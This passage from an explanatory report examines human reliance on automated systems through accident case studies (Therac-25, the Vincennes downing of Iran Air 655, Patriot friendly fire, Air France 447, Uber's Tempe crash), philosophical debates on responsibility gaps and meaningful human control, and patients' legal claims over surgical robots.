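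The operator relied on a false reading, but she had almost nothing to check it against. The strong beam had overwhelmed the machine's radiation detectors, which then registered a low dose. The students in Skitka's study had accurate gauges on the same screen. Harmless stoppages were also common. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. Even at ten a day, an operator would dismiss about 2,500 harmless faults in a working year.

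AECL had more opportunity to discover the problem. In June 1985 a hospital physicist in Marietta, Georgia, asked whether the machine could have burned a patient, and AECL's engineers told him it could not. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the next month, AECL blamed a switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It modified the switch system and told hospitals that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. When staff in Yakima, Washington, reported a suspicious burn, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused it. The staff, who had seen the claim of improved safety, accepted this answer.

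AECL's confidence rested partly on a 1983 safety analysis that put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. The analysis excluded programming errors, so the figure was not evidence that the program was safe.

A second patient in Tyler received a fatal overdose three weeks after the first. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault by typing quickly. The older Therac-20 had the same error. Students' erratic typing had been blowing fuses on the University of Chicago's Therac-20 for years, but its hardware locks had kept the beam off. This is unusually good evidence that removing the locks from the Therac-25 mattered, because the same error occurred on machines with and without them.

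In January 1987 a different software error caused another overdose in Yakima. On every 256th pass through one routine, a counter returned to zero, which made the software skip a check of the turntable's position. The next month American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. AECL later added hardware that cut the beam after a single abnormal pulse, a separate turntable sensor and clearer error messages. Operators also had to re-enter the whole treatment after any dose fault.

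Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents. Leveson and Turner worked from lawsuits and regulators' files. They could learn nothing about the background of the software's only programmer, or establish which errors caused the first three overdoses.

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment across the control room.

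Kahn and colleagues cite the downing of the Iran Air flight as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis, the ship's combat system, correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its output. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contradicts the claim that Aegis identified the aircraft. In it, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explains that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so people had to do it. Aegis tracked the aircraft's position, speed and altitude, and picked up the codes from its transponder, a radio device that answers identification signals.

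| What the crew reported | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|
| A military transponder code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | Only a code of the kind that airliners use, though military aircraft can send it too |
| Descending, at about 7,800 feet | Climbing steadily, at about 12,950 feet when the first missile left |
| A speed of 445 knots | A speed of about 385 knots |

The F-14 label probably came from over-reliance on another piece of equipment. An operator read transponder codes on an indicator that did not automatically follow the aircraft he had selected. It stayed set to the area around Bandar Abbas for about 90 seconds and probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The operator announced an F-14, and most of the team accepted this. One officer stood up and suggested it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

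Aegis had the correct altitude, but the crew could read it only on small individual consoles. The four large screens Rogers was using could not show altitude as it changed. In the half-minute before he decided to fire, a petty officer called out that the aircraft was descending. The officer advising Rogers on air defence could have checked the console in front of him, but he passed the report on instead. He later testified that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

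Navy medical staff suggested that the petty officer was convinced an attack was coming and had unconsciously made the numbers fit that belief. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the petty officer might also have confused range with altitude. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* instead traces the error to a changed track number. Flight 655 was first assigned 4474, but the computer changed this to 4131 and gave the old number to an American jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, he received an accurate report on the American jet.

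Fogarty's team ruled out one kind of track-number confusion, in which two aircraft share a number on the data link between ships. But its timeline shows that an operator briefly selected track 4474 about two minutes before the launch, when that aircraft was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. That is far closer to the speed the crew mistakenly attributed to Flight 655 than the airliner's actual speed was. The recordings are not enough to determine whether the crew confused the two tracks, because investigators could not recover what Rogers and his two senior officers did at their consoles.

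On either account, the officers trusted a transponder reading that they had matched to the wrong source, then neglected a reliable instrument or used it to check the wrong aircraft. "Algorithm aversion" is a poor description of this, because nothing in the findings suggests that they read the correct altitude and rejected it. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, also over-relied on Aegis. He judged the aircraft to be an airliner but didn't share his assessment because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information.

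The crew's expectation of an attack was more reasonable than it now looks. In the month before, American ships in the Gulf had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. But ships presumably challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, so these figures are a poor guide to overall traffic. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the region's air traffic control in one week that July.

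Senior officers drew different conclusions from the same recordings. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. The investigation led to recommendations to show altitude on the large screens, make the transponder indicator follow the selected aircraft and train crews in simulations that mix airliners with attackers. The United States later paid compensation to the victims' families.

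### Patriot missiles and allied aircraft

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks targets by radar and fires missiles at them. A psychologist with long experience of the system, writing for the think tank CNAS (2017), says it has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* reports that the Americans had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot (The Register, 2004).

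The British board of inquiry found several causes. Defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the Tornado and then followed its rules for self-defence. Those rules depended on classification criteria in Patriot's computer. According to a copy of the findings in *Gulf Tornado BOI Published*, the criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, rather than just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them.

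The Tornado's identification equipment should have shown that it was friendly, but the equipment had probably lost power. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that it seemed to the aircraft's crew to be working normally. The Patriot battery was operating "autonomously", meaning without its full communications links, and its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board concluded that if the battery's crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

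The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot missile system's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, when hesitation could be fatal. But in 30 days of fighting in Iraq, Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

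As in the earlier example of base rates, even a very accurate machine can be wrong in a large share of its alerts when real threats are rare. The batteries shot down two aircraft by mistake in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,500. But they had only 11 engagements, nine with missiles and two with these aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were errors, the figure the US Army Research Laboratory gives. The true rate of misclassification was probably higher, since the two aircraft are only the cases in which a battery fired and hit.

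Crews had also lost some of the skill they needed to question the computer. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army said in a briefing that operators had become less skilled at following all air traffic because their training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years. This resembles deskilling, though the choice of training caused it as much as long reliance on the machine did.

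That focus followed a failure in 1991, when a software fault kept a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia from tracking an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 Americans. The Defense Science Board counted eight successful interceptions and a ninth probable one in 2003, with no damage or deaths from the missiles. More human checking might have saved the two aircraft, but it would also have taken time in the nine cases where the alert was real.

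The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also called for fixing the military identification system, which had performed very poorly in Iraq and in many earlier exercises. The full report is classified, and even with access to secret evidence, the board often lacked the data to determine exact causes.

### Air France Flight 447

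The pilots of Air France Flight 447 failed to act on a correct warning. On 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. According to the 2012 final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, the autopilot and automatic thrust control then disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without their usual protection against a stall, which is a loss of lift that occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. The captain had just left to rest, so two co-pilots were in charge.

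The aircraft was still flying safely, and valid speed readings returned within about a minute. But the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to nearly 38,000, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but none of the three identified the problem. Less than three minutes later the aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone aboard.

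The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that they had stalled. Their speed readings had just failed, which gave them some reason to doubt other indications. The flight director, a pair of bars that guides a pilot's steering, disappeared and reappeared several times and sometimes showed that the nose should go up. The pilots may therefore have ignored a correct stall warning while following the flight director's misleading guidance.

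The stall warning was also confusing. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treated the readings of the wings' angle as invalid and silenced the warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed. A pilot who did not know this could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was making things worse.

Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand or dealing with unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Crews on earlier A330 and A340 flights that the BEA examined had lost airspeed readings and kept control, so the original fault was survivable. But this crew's confusion was probably not unusual, since nearly all the airline pilots in Casner's simulator also flew too slowly when their airspeed readings were false.

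Airlines replaced the type of speed probe that had iced up. The BEA recommended training pilots more in manual flying and stall recovery, reviewing the stall warning's logic, and considering a display that directly shows pilots the wings' angle to the oncoming air. Investigators still do not know exactly what the pilot at the controls saw, because the flight recorder did not store the speed displayed on his side of the cockpit.

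### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was driving itself while Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, supervised from behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact.

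The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

Uber's software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before taking emergency action, so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second, and it sounded an alert and began to slow only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also set Volvo's built-in emergency braking to be disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. In simulations by Volvo, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations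 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Vasquez had spent much of the journey looking down. According to the NTSB, she was watching her phone and looked back at the road about one second before the impact. The NTSB considered this a typical effect of automation complacency and judged that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the harm. This is a clear case of over-reliance, because Vasquez could have seen the road herself and her job was to watch it.

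Uber had made that job harder by recently cutting the number of people in each car from two to one, and managers rarely reviewed footage from the driver-facing camera. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing and noted that Herzberg was impaired by drugs.

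Uber later put a second person back in its test cars, monitored drivers' attention, removed the one-second pause and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Some researchers regard her as an example of a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failure of a whole system.

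### What the last person could still do

Telling people to be more sceptical of machines might have saved the Tornado's crew and Herzberg, but it would not have helped the pilots of Flight 447, who needed to believe the stall warning. Telling people to trust machines more would have had the opposite effects. As in the experiments on remedies, people needed a way to tell when the machine was right.

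The people at the end of each chain had very different means of checking the machine. The operator in Tyler had no independent measure of the dose and could not hear the patient. The Patriot crew had only a minute to decide, limited contact with other units and an identification system with a poor record. On the Vincennes, the correct altitude was displayed nearby, but not where the captain was looking. The co-pilots heard a correct warning but lacked the training to make sense of it. Vasquez had the best evidence, because she could see the road through her windscreen, but she was alone on a monotonous task that rarely required her to do anything.

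Engineers had often created these conditions for sensible reasons. Therac-25 operators had complained that entering treatments took too long, so AECL let them copy settings by pressing the return key, which made the fatal quick edits easier. Uber's one-second pause kept the car from braking for objects that were not there. Both changes removed a nuisance but made safety depend more on a person noticing a rare failure. Patriot's broad criteria, by contrast, reduced the chance of missing a missile but left crews to pick out more false alarms.

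### Hindsight and the successes nobody investigates

Accident investigators know the outcome, which makes the decisive clue look more obvious than it was. Rogers had a few minutes in a noisy room to decide, whereas Fogarty's team had recordings that specialists had analysed line by line. Investigators can limit hindsight by working out what each person could have known at each moment, as Fogarty's team tried to do with its timeline. A better test of whether the mistake was unusual is to put other trained people in the same situation without telling them the outcome, as Casner did with false airspeed readings.

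Selection bias is harder to correct, because nobody opens an investigation when a person rightly trusts a machine or rightly overrules it. Suppose crews obey a certain warning 99,000 times and crash 99 times, and ignore it 1,000 times and crash 100 times. The accident files would show almost as many crashes after obeying the warning as after ignoring it, although ignoring it was 100 times as dangerous. Counting famous accidents therefore can't show whether over-reliance or under-reliance is more common, or how much to trust a particular machine.

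The best of these investigations compared the accident with other cases. The Therac-25 could be compared with the Therac-20, which had the same software error but also had hardware locks. The BEA compared its accident with earlier flights, and Patriot's nine successful or probably successful interceptions are cases in which acting on the computer's alert was right. Without such comparisons, an investigation can establish how a failure happened and which design or procedure allowed it, but not how often it happens.

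Investigators also depend on people with something to lose. The US military investigated its own ship without the airliner's flight recorder or wreckage, which only Iran could have supplied. AECL told hospitals that it knew of no other overdoses when it had evidence of some. Even a full and honest inquiry comes after people have died, so reports of near misses can be more useful if somebody acts on them.

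Less than a month before the Vincennes fired on 3 July, the warship USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and almost hit another airliner. Dubai's air traffic controllers protested and the American embassy apologised, but when the Vincennes fired, the Navy's standard warnings still did not make clear which aircraft a ship was addressing.

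## Arguments about who is responsible when a machine contributes to a death

Accident investigators can establish what an operator or pilot saw and did, but not whether it is fair to blame them. Some philosophers argue that certain machines will cause deaths for which nobody can fairly be blamed, and they call this a responsibility gap. Others think people can still answer for such deaths, or that some gaps do little harm.

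An invented case makes the arguments easier to compare. A hospital has a robot that removes gallbladders. The robot marks each cut on a screen and makes it once the surgeon presses a pedal to approve it. Its software keeps learning from the hospital's operations. One day it mistakes the main bile duct for the small duct that drains the gallbladder. The surgeon approves the cut, bile leaks into the abdomen, and the patient dies of an infection. No hospital uses such a robot yet, but the experiments with pigs described earlier were a step towards one.

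### How a responsibility gap could arise

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the view that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who had this control. Operators who know what the machine will do are responsible for the results of using it as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does something else. People who burn down their house with a candle are to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

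A learning machine does not fit this division because its behaviour depends partly on what happens after the sale. Programmers cannot read what a neural network has learned and can only test it. Some systems also learn by trial and error while in use, so mistakes are part of how they work. In the gallbladder case, the manufacturer could argue that the software changed after delivery, and the surgeon could argue that this error was not in the manual. Matthias concludes that if neither could have predicted or prevented the cut, it is unjust to hold either responsible. He thinks society will not give up such machines, so the gap will widen.

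Matthias accepts that some accidents have always been nobody's fault, and that society shares their cost through taxes and insurance. He also accepts that a manufacturer may be to blame for selling a machine without proper warnings. But he denies that statistics provide the foresight needed to hold someone responsible. Knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out an error by any particular lift.

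Much of the later disagreement is about this point. If the robot cuts the wrong duct in one operation in 2,000, neither the surgeon nor the hospital can foresee which patient it will harm. But a hospital that plans 10,000 operations can expect about five such injuries, and people often blame others for taking a risk they knew about.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asks whom a court should try. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and they control it less as it learns and decides more for itself, much as parents stop controlling their grown children. The commander accepted a risk by sending it, as with artillery shells that may miss. Sparrow thinks this is enough to make commanders responsible for the weapons that existed in 2007, but not for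 a weapon that really chooses its own targets.

The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that nobody can be morally responsible unless punishing them makes sense, and that punishment requires an ability to suffer. A machine whose suffering deserved our sympathy would be a moral person. Sending it to war would then be as serious as sending a soldier, which defeats the purpose of building it. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can act outside their commander's control but are too young to take full responsibility.

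He doubts that human approval solves the problem for long. Combat is getting faster, and enemies can attack the radio links people use to supervise weapons, so armies will face pressure to let the machines act alone. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on software to identify the aircraft on the screen. The surgeon's pedal has the same weakness if the surgeon relies on the robot's labels to tell one duct from another.

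Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because respect for an enemy requires that somebody answer for killing them. This premise is harder to apply to surgery, because a patient can agree to a known risk in return for a benefit, while enemy soldiers do not agree to the weapons used against them. In a hospital, a responsibility gap looks more like a drawback to weigh against the lives a robot saves than a reason to ban the robot.

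### Four kinds of responsibility gap

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that earlier writers treated several problems as one. It distinguishes four kinds of responsibility, each of which can fail separately.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | How it could fail in the gallbladder case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone deserves blame because of what they intended, knew or controlled | The manufacturer, hospital and surgeon all have a reasonable excuse |
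| Moral accountability | People can explain their reasons to one another | The surgeon cannot tell the family why the robot chose that duct |
| Public accountability | Public bodies explain their conduct and face consequences for it | A public hospital cannot explain the error because the manufacturer keeps the software secret |
| Active responsibility | People know their duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to carry it out | Engineers leave errors for surgeons to catch, but nobody has taught the surgeons how the software fails |

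A remedy for one failure may not help with the others. An insurer could compensate the family without anyone explaining the death. Engineers might work out the cause months later, which would help the surgeon explain the death but would not show that anyone could have prevented it. Blame also doesn't always require an explanation of the software. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable vehicle on public roads can be culpable for a death even if nobody understands exactly why the vehicle crashed.

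They also deny that learning machines are the only cause of these gaps. Large organisations have long divided decisions among so many people that no individual seems to blame for the result, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. So a robot whose software stopped learning before it reached the hospital could still leave a gap in responsibility.

Active responsibility, unlike the other three, concerns what people do before anyone is harmed. When it fails, somebody is often to blame. The engineers are at least partly culpable for the death if they should have realised that surgeons could not catch the robot's errors. Looking for neglected duties can therefore show that somebody was culpable when it seemed that nobody was.

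### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats who want limits on autonomous weapons often call for "meaningful human control", but the phrase leaves unclear what a person has to do. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two necessary conditions for it, based on a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza.

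The condition they call tracking requires the whole system, including its human operators, to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that it would act differently if those facts were different. They give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from huskies. It did well, but researchers found that it was looking for snow in the background. Similarly, a robot that recognised a duct by its usual position on the screen might succeed in most operations and fail on a patient with unusual anatomy.

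The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This person need not be present when the harm occurs. Drunk drivers may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

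Suppose the robot proposes a cut every five seconds and the surgeon needs 20 seconds to check one. The surgeon can check at most a quarter of the cuts and must approve the rest on trust. The surgeon would approve those cuts whether or not the robot had marked the right duct, so the approval does not depend on anything in the patient's body. For those cuts, whether the system meets the tracking condition depends on the software alone.

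The surgeon may also fail the tracing condition. Surgeons know that people will blame them if a patient dies, but this one may not know when the software tends to fail. The engineers know when it fails but assume the surgeon is checking. Each therefore has only half of the understanding that tracing requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders and consider it a responsibility gap.

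The result changes if someone knew about the problem. If the hospital's medical director set the pace, understood the software's weaknesses and realised that surgeons could not keep up, responsibility for the death traces back to the director. Surgeons may share the responsibility if they also knew this and were free to refuse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that users should check beforehand whether a system will let them do their duty, and designers should make this check possible.

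Their account allows other remedies besides slowing the robot down. The hospital could reserve the robot for patients whose scans show ordinary anatomy, just as a city could give self-driving cars separate lanes so that they never meet cyclists. Having a person approve each cut is neither sufficient for meaningful control nor always necessary.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not claim that meaningful control makes a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it by their definition. They leave open whose reasons matter and how reliably a system must respond to them. Two doctors could accept both of their conditions for control and still disagree about whether one wrong cut in 2,000 operations is acceptable.

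### Moral crumple zones and moral buffers

People may blame someone for a death even while philosophers disagree about whether anyone deserves the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares operators of automated systems to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When such a system fails, the nearest person takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation.

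One of her main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct display of how much cooling water was in a key tank, so operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Later accounts also blamed the design of the control room, and managers who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with clogged filters.

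Rules can create the same imbalance. Elish notes that American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for a flight, although computers control most of it. Under the certification standard, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope with a confusing emergency, only the pilot is considered to have failed under that standard.

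Operators are not always blamed. After the Therac-25 overdoses, newspapers reported a computer malfunction. Elish suggests that this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had found the manufacturer at fault, and partly because the operators had almost no way to detect the overdoses. She relies on a few famous accidents and their news coverage, which are not enough to establish how often operators are unfairly blamed.

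An operator who gets too much of the blame may still be partly at fault. The Three Mile Island operators made the accident worse, and the safety driver in the Tempe crash was looking at her phone. Elish's argument is more convincing as a reason to look for causes beyond the operator than as a reason to excuse operators entirely.

Machines may also make people feel less responsible before anything goes wrong. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) uses the term "moral buffer" for the psychological distance that a computer creates between people and the effects of their actions. People may feel that the machine is in charge, or find it easier to harm someone who is far away or appears only as a mark on a screen.

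Cummings draws on Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give electric shocks to a person who was secretly an actor. By her account, 70% refused when they could see the person, but only 35% refused when they could not. This is good evidence that distance matters, but the volunteers were responding to a human experimenter's orders, not a computer's recommendation. The experiments are also a poor model for surgery, because the surgeon is near the patient and watches the operation closely.

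Better evidence for a buffer comes from Skitka, who found that students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility were more likely to follow its wrong instructions. This correlation does not prove that the feeling caused the mistakes, and some students may have reported the feeling to excuse their mistakes. Dobos and colleagues suggest that soldiers may defer to AI partly to avoid guilt if a decision turns out badly. The AI labels had no clear effect on their cadets' decisions, but nobody can feel as guilty about killing a person in a filmed exercise as in war.

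The two effects can occur together because a moral buffer changes how people feel before a death and a moral crumple zone determines whom others blame after it. A surgeon who approves a cut every five seconds may come to feel that the robot has already decided, and so feel too little responsibility. If the patient dies, the hospital can produce a record showing that the surgeon pressed the pedal, and the surgeon then receives too much blame.

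The surgeon's approval can also act as a moral buffer for other people. Engineers may worry less about a rare error if they believe a doctor will catch it, and managers may worry less about the pace of work if a doctor has formally approved every cut. Telling surgeons more firmly that they are responsible could make this worse. Hospitals would do better to give them enough time to check, information about how the software fails, and the authority to stop without penalty.

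### Whether existing practices already assign responsibility

Several critics think the argument for a responsibility gap sets too high a standard for control. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2019) rejects the premise that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. He argues that people can be responsible because they were in command, even if they did not choose each act. On this view, a hospital that decides to use the gallbladder robot has some control over any deaths the robot causes.

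But someone can have control over a death without being at fault for it. Suppose surgeons working alone cut the wrong duct in six operations in 2,000 and the robot in only one. A hospital that chose the robot, trained its staff and warned its patients would seem to have acted well, yet patients would still die of the robot's errors. Himmelreich's argument makes it harder to claim that nobody had control over these deaths, but it leaves open whether anyone did something wrong.

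Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that nobody may be culpable when a machine contributes to a death, but they deny that this is new or necessarily a problem. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's account of their view, bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this. Simpson and Müller require a technology to reduce total risk and to keep each person's risk as low as is technically feasible. Under that standard, a hospital could not justify a surgical robot by its average results if the robot put patients with unusual anatomy in much more danger than necessary.

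Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in responsibility are unavoidable and acceptable, but they object that nobody yet knows what counts as reasonable care with an opaque machine that several companies and its users help to shape. They also fear that a standard based on technical feasibility would leave engineers to decide how much danger patients must accept. This objection gets weaker with more experience and public rules, as happened with bridges, but a hospital buying one of the first such robots would have little of either to guide it.

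The philosopher Peter Königs (2022) puts the burden of proof on those who fear responsibility gaps, arguing that they have not made clear when a gap occurs or why it would be bad. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, however, warn that people who can always excuse themselves have less incentive to prevent harm, that victims may go without compensation, and that grieving families may look for a scapegoat. Regulators and insurers could deal with much of the first two problems without finding a culprit. That would still leave the family's wish for someone to answer for the death, and philosophers disagree about how much weight that wish deserves when nobody did wrong.

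Daniel Tigard (2021) goes further and denies that there is any gap. He holds that responsibility takes several forms and that people's ways of assigning it are flexible enough to include new technology. In the gallbladder case, the surgeon could explain the decision to operate, the hospital could apologise and change its rules, and engineers could correct the robot. These steps would satisfy many of the demands people make after a death. But correcting a robot is not the same as blaming it, so Tigard's view will not persuade anyone who thinks that after some deaths someone must be blamed.

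Organisations could also be held responsible, since people already blame hospitals and companies for harm that no single employee caused. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count organisations among the reasons responsibility is hard to assign. A company cannot feel guilt, and it can pay a fine without any of its managers changing how they work.

Other critics object to how Sparrow describes the machine. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle, and that arguments like his rest on an incoherent idea of them. If a weapon does not really make decisions, its acts remain the acts of the people who built and used it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* questions whether punishing a machine is as pointless as Sparrow assumes. Sparrow later acknowledged, in *Robots and respect*, that the strongest argument that autonomous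 weapons disrespect the enemy depends on seeing the robot as the killer, and not just as a commander's means of killing. He still thought there were sufficient grounds to demand a ban.

### Whether some gaps are welcome

John Danaher (2022) questions whether people should always try to close responsibility gaps. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs someone or sacrifices something important. A person who makes such a choice may carry the burden for years, and asking a colleague to make it only moves the burden. Danaher argues that handing some of these choices to a machine could spare everyone that burden, but only if people accept that nobody will be fully responsible for the result.

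Suppose two patients with equally strong claims urgently need a hospital's only gallbladder robot. Whichever patient the surgeon chooses, the other remains in danger. Letting software choose could spare the surgeon years of guilt without making either patient worse off.

But somebody has to decide how the software will choose. If the hospital's managers tell it to prefer younger patients, they have made the tragic choice in advance and should have to defend it. A lottery would avoid this, but it could be run without AI. Danaher's argument also does not cover the wrong cut to the bile duct, which was a mistake rather than a tragic choice.

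The relief that Danaher values is also hard to distinguish in practice from the moral buffer that Cummings fears. A surgeon who no longer agonises over impossible choices may take less care with ordinary ones. These arguments do not establish whether people can learn to let go of responsibility for the impossible choices while keeping it for the ordinary ones, which is a question for psychologists.

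## What injured patients and road users can claim in law

Courts must decide injury claims even if philosophers disagree about whether anyone deserves blame. An injured person can win compensation without proving moral guilt, and a manufacturer may have to pay even if nobody at the company was careless. But the injured person must choose whom to sue and prove particular facts against each defendant, often from records that the defendant keeps.

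### A patient with three possible defendants

In 2008 a surgeon at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State used a da Vinci robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. It was the surgeon's first such operation without an experienced colleague supervising, according to a law firm's summary, *Dangerous Medical Device Manufacturers Owe Legal Duty to Warn Hospital*. Taylor weighed 280 pounds and had already had three operations on his lower abdomen, which can leave scar tissue. Intuitive, the robot's manufacturer, had advised surgeons to start with easier patients. Taylor suffered serious complications and has since died. He had sued the surgeon, the hospital and Intuitive, and the surgeon and hospital settled, according to Horty Springer's *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (2017).

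| Defendant | What the patient usually has to prove | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | The surgeon took less care than a competent surgeon would have, and this caused the injury | Operation notes and any video, mostly at the hospital |
| Hospital | The hospital was careless in approving, training or supervising the surgeon, or in maintaining the robot | Staff files and maintenance records at the hospital |
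| Manufacturer | A defect in how the company built the robot, designed it or warned about it caused the injury | Device logs, test results and earlier complaints, mostly at the company |

The claim against a surgeon is for negligence. Taylor could argue that a competent surgeon would not have chosen a heavy patient with a scarred abdomen for a first unsupervised robotic operation. Patients usually need another surgeon to testify about what a competent surgeon would have done. They must also show that the carelessness, rather than the ordinary risk of the operation, more likely than not caused the injury.

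Relying on a machine that turns out to be wrong is not automatically negligent. If a navigation screen shows an instrument in the wrong place, and competent surgeons would have trusted the screen, the patient will probably lose a claim against the surgeon. That is fair to the surgeon, who made a sound decision that had a bad outcome, but the patient then needs a claim against someone else.

Hospitals are generally liable for the negligence of surgeons they employ. Many American surgeons are independent, however, and their patients have to show that the hospital itself was negligent. For example, it may have let a surgeon use the robot too early or ignored a recall notice. Decisions about which surgeons may use the robot, known as credentialing, are hard to examine because most states keep much of a hospital's internal review of its doctors confidential.

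An injured patient can claim that the manufacturer built one robot badly, designed the whole model badly or gave poor warnings. To prove a design defect, patients in many states have to show that a safer design was feasible. Someone injured when a da Vinci 5 viewer went dark could argue that the robot should have stopped its instruments automatically. The recall of those viewers would help show a defect, but the patient would still have to prove that a viewer failed during the operation and that the failure caused the injury.

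The robot's logs might settle that. Intuitive often refers to its own review of them when it comments on adverse event reports, so the company may know more about an operation than the patient's lawyer. With AI software, the lawyer also needs to know which version was running and what it displayed, since an update may have changed the program before any expert examines it. If nobody saved the picture the surgeon saw, the patient may be unable to prove that it was wrong. Lawyers therefore write early to the hospital and the manufacturer to demand that they preserve their records, and later ask a court to order disclosure.

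### Warning the doctor or the hospital

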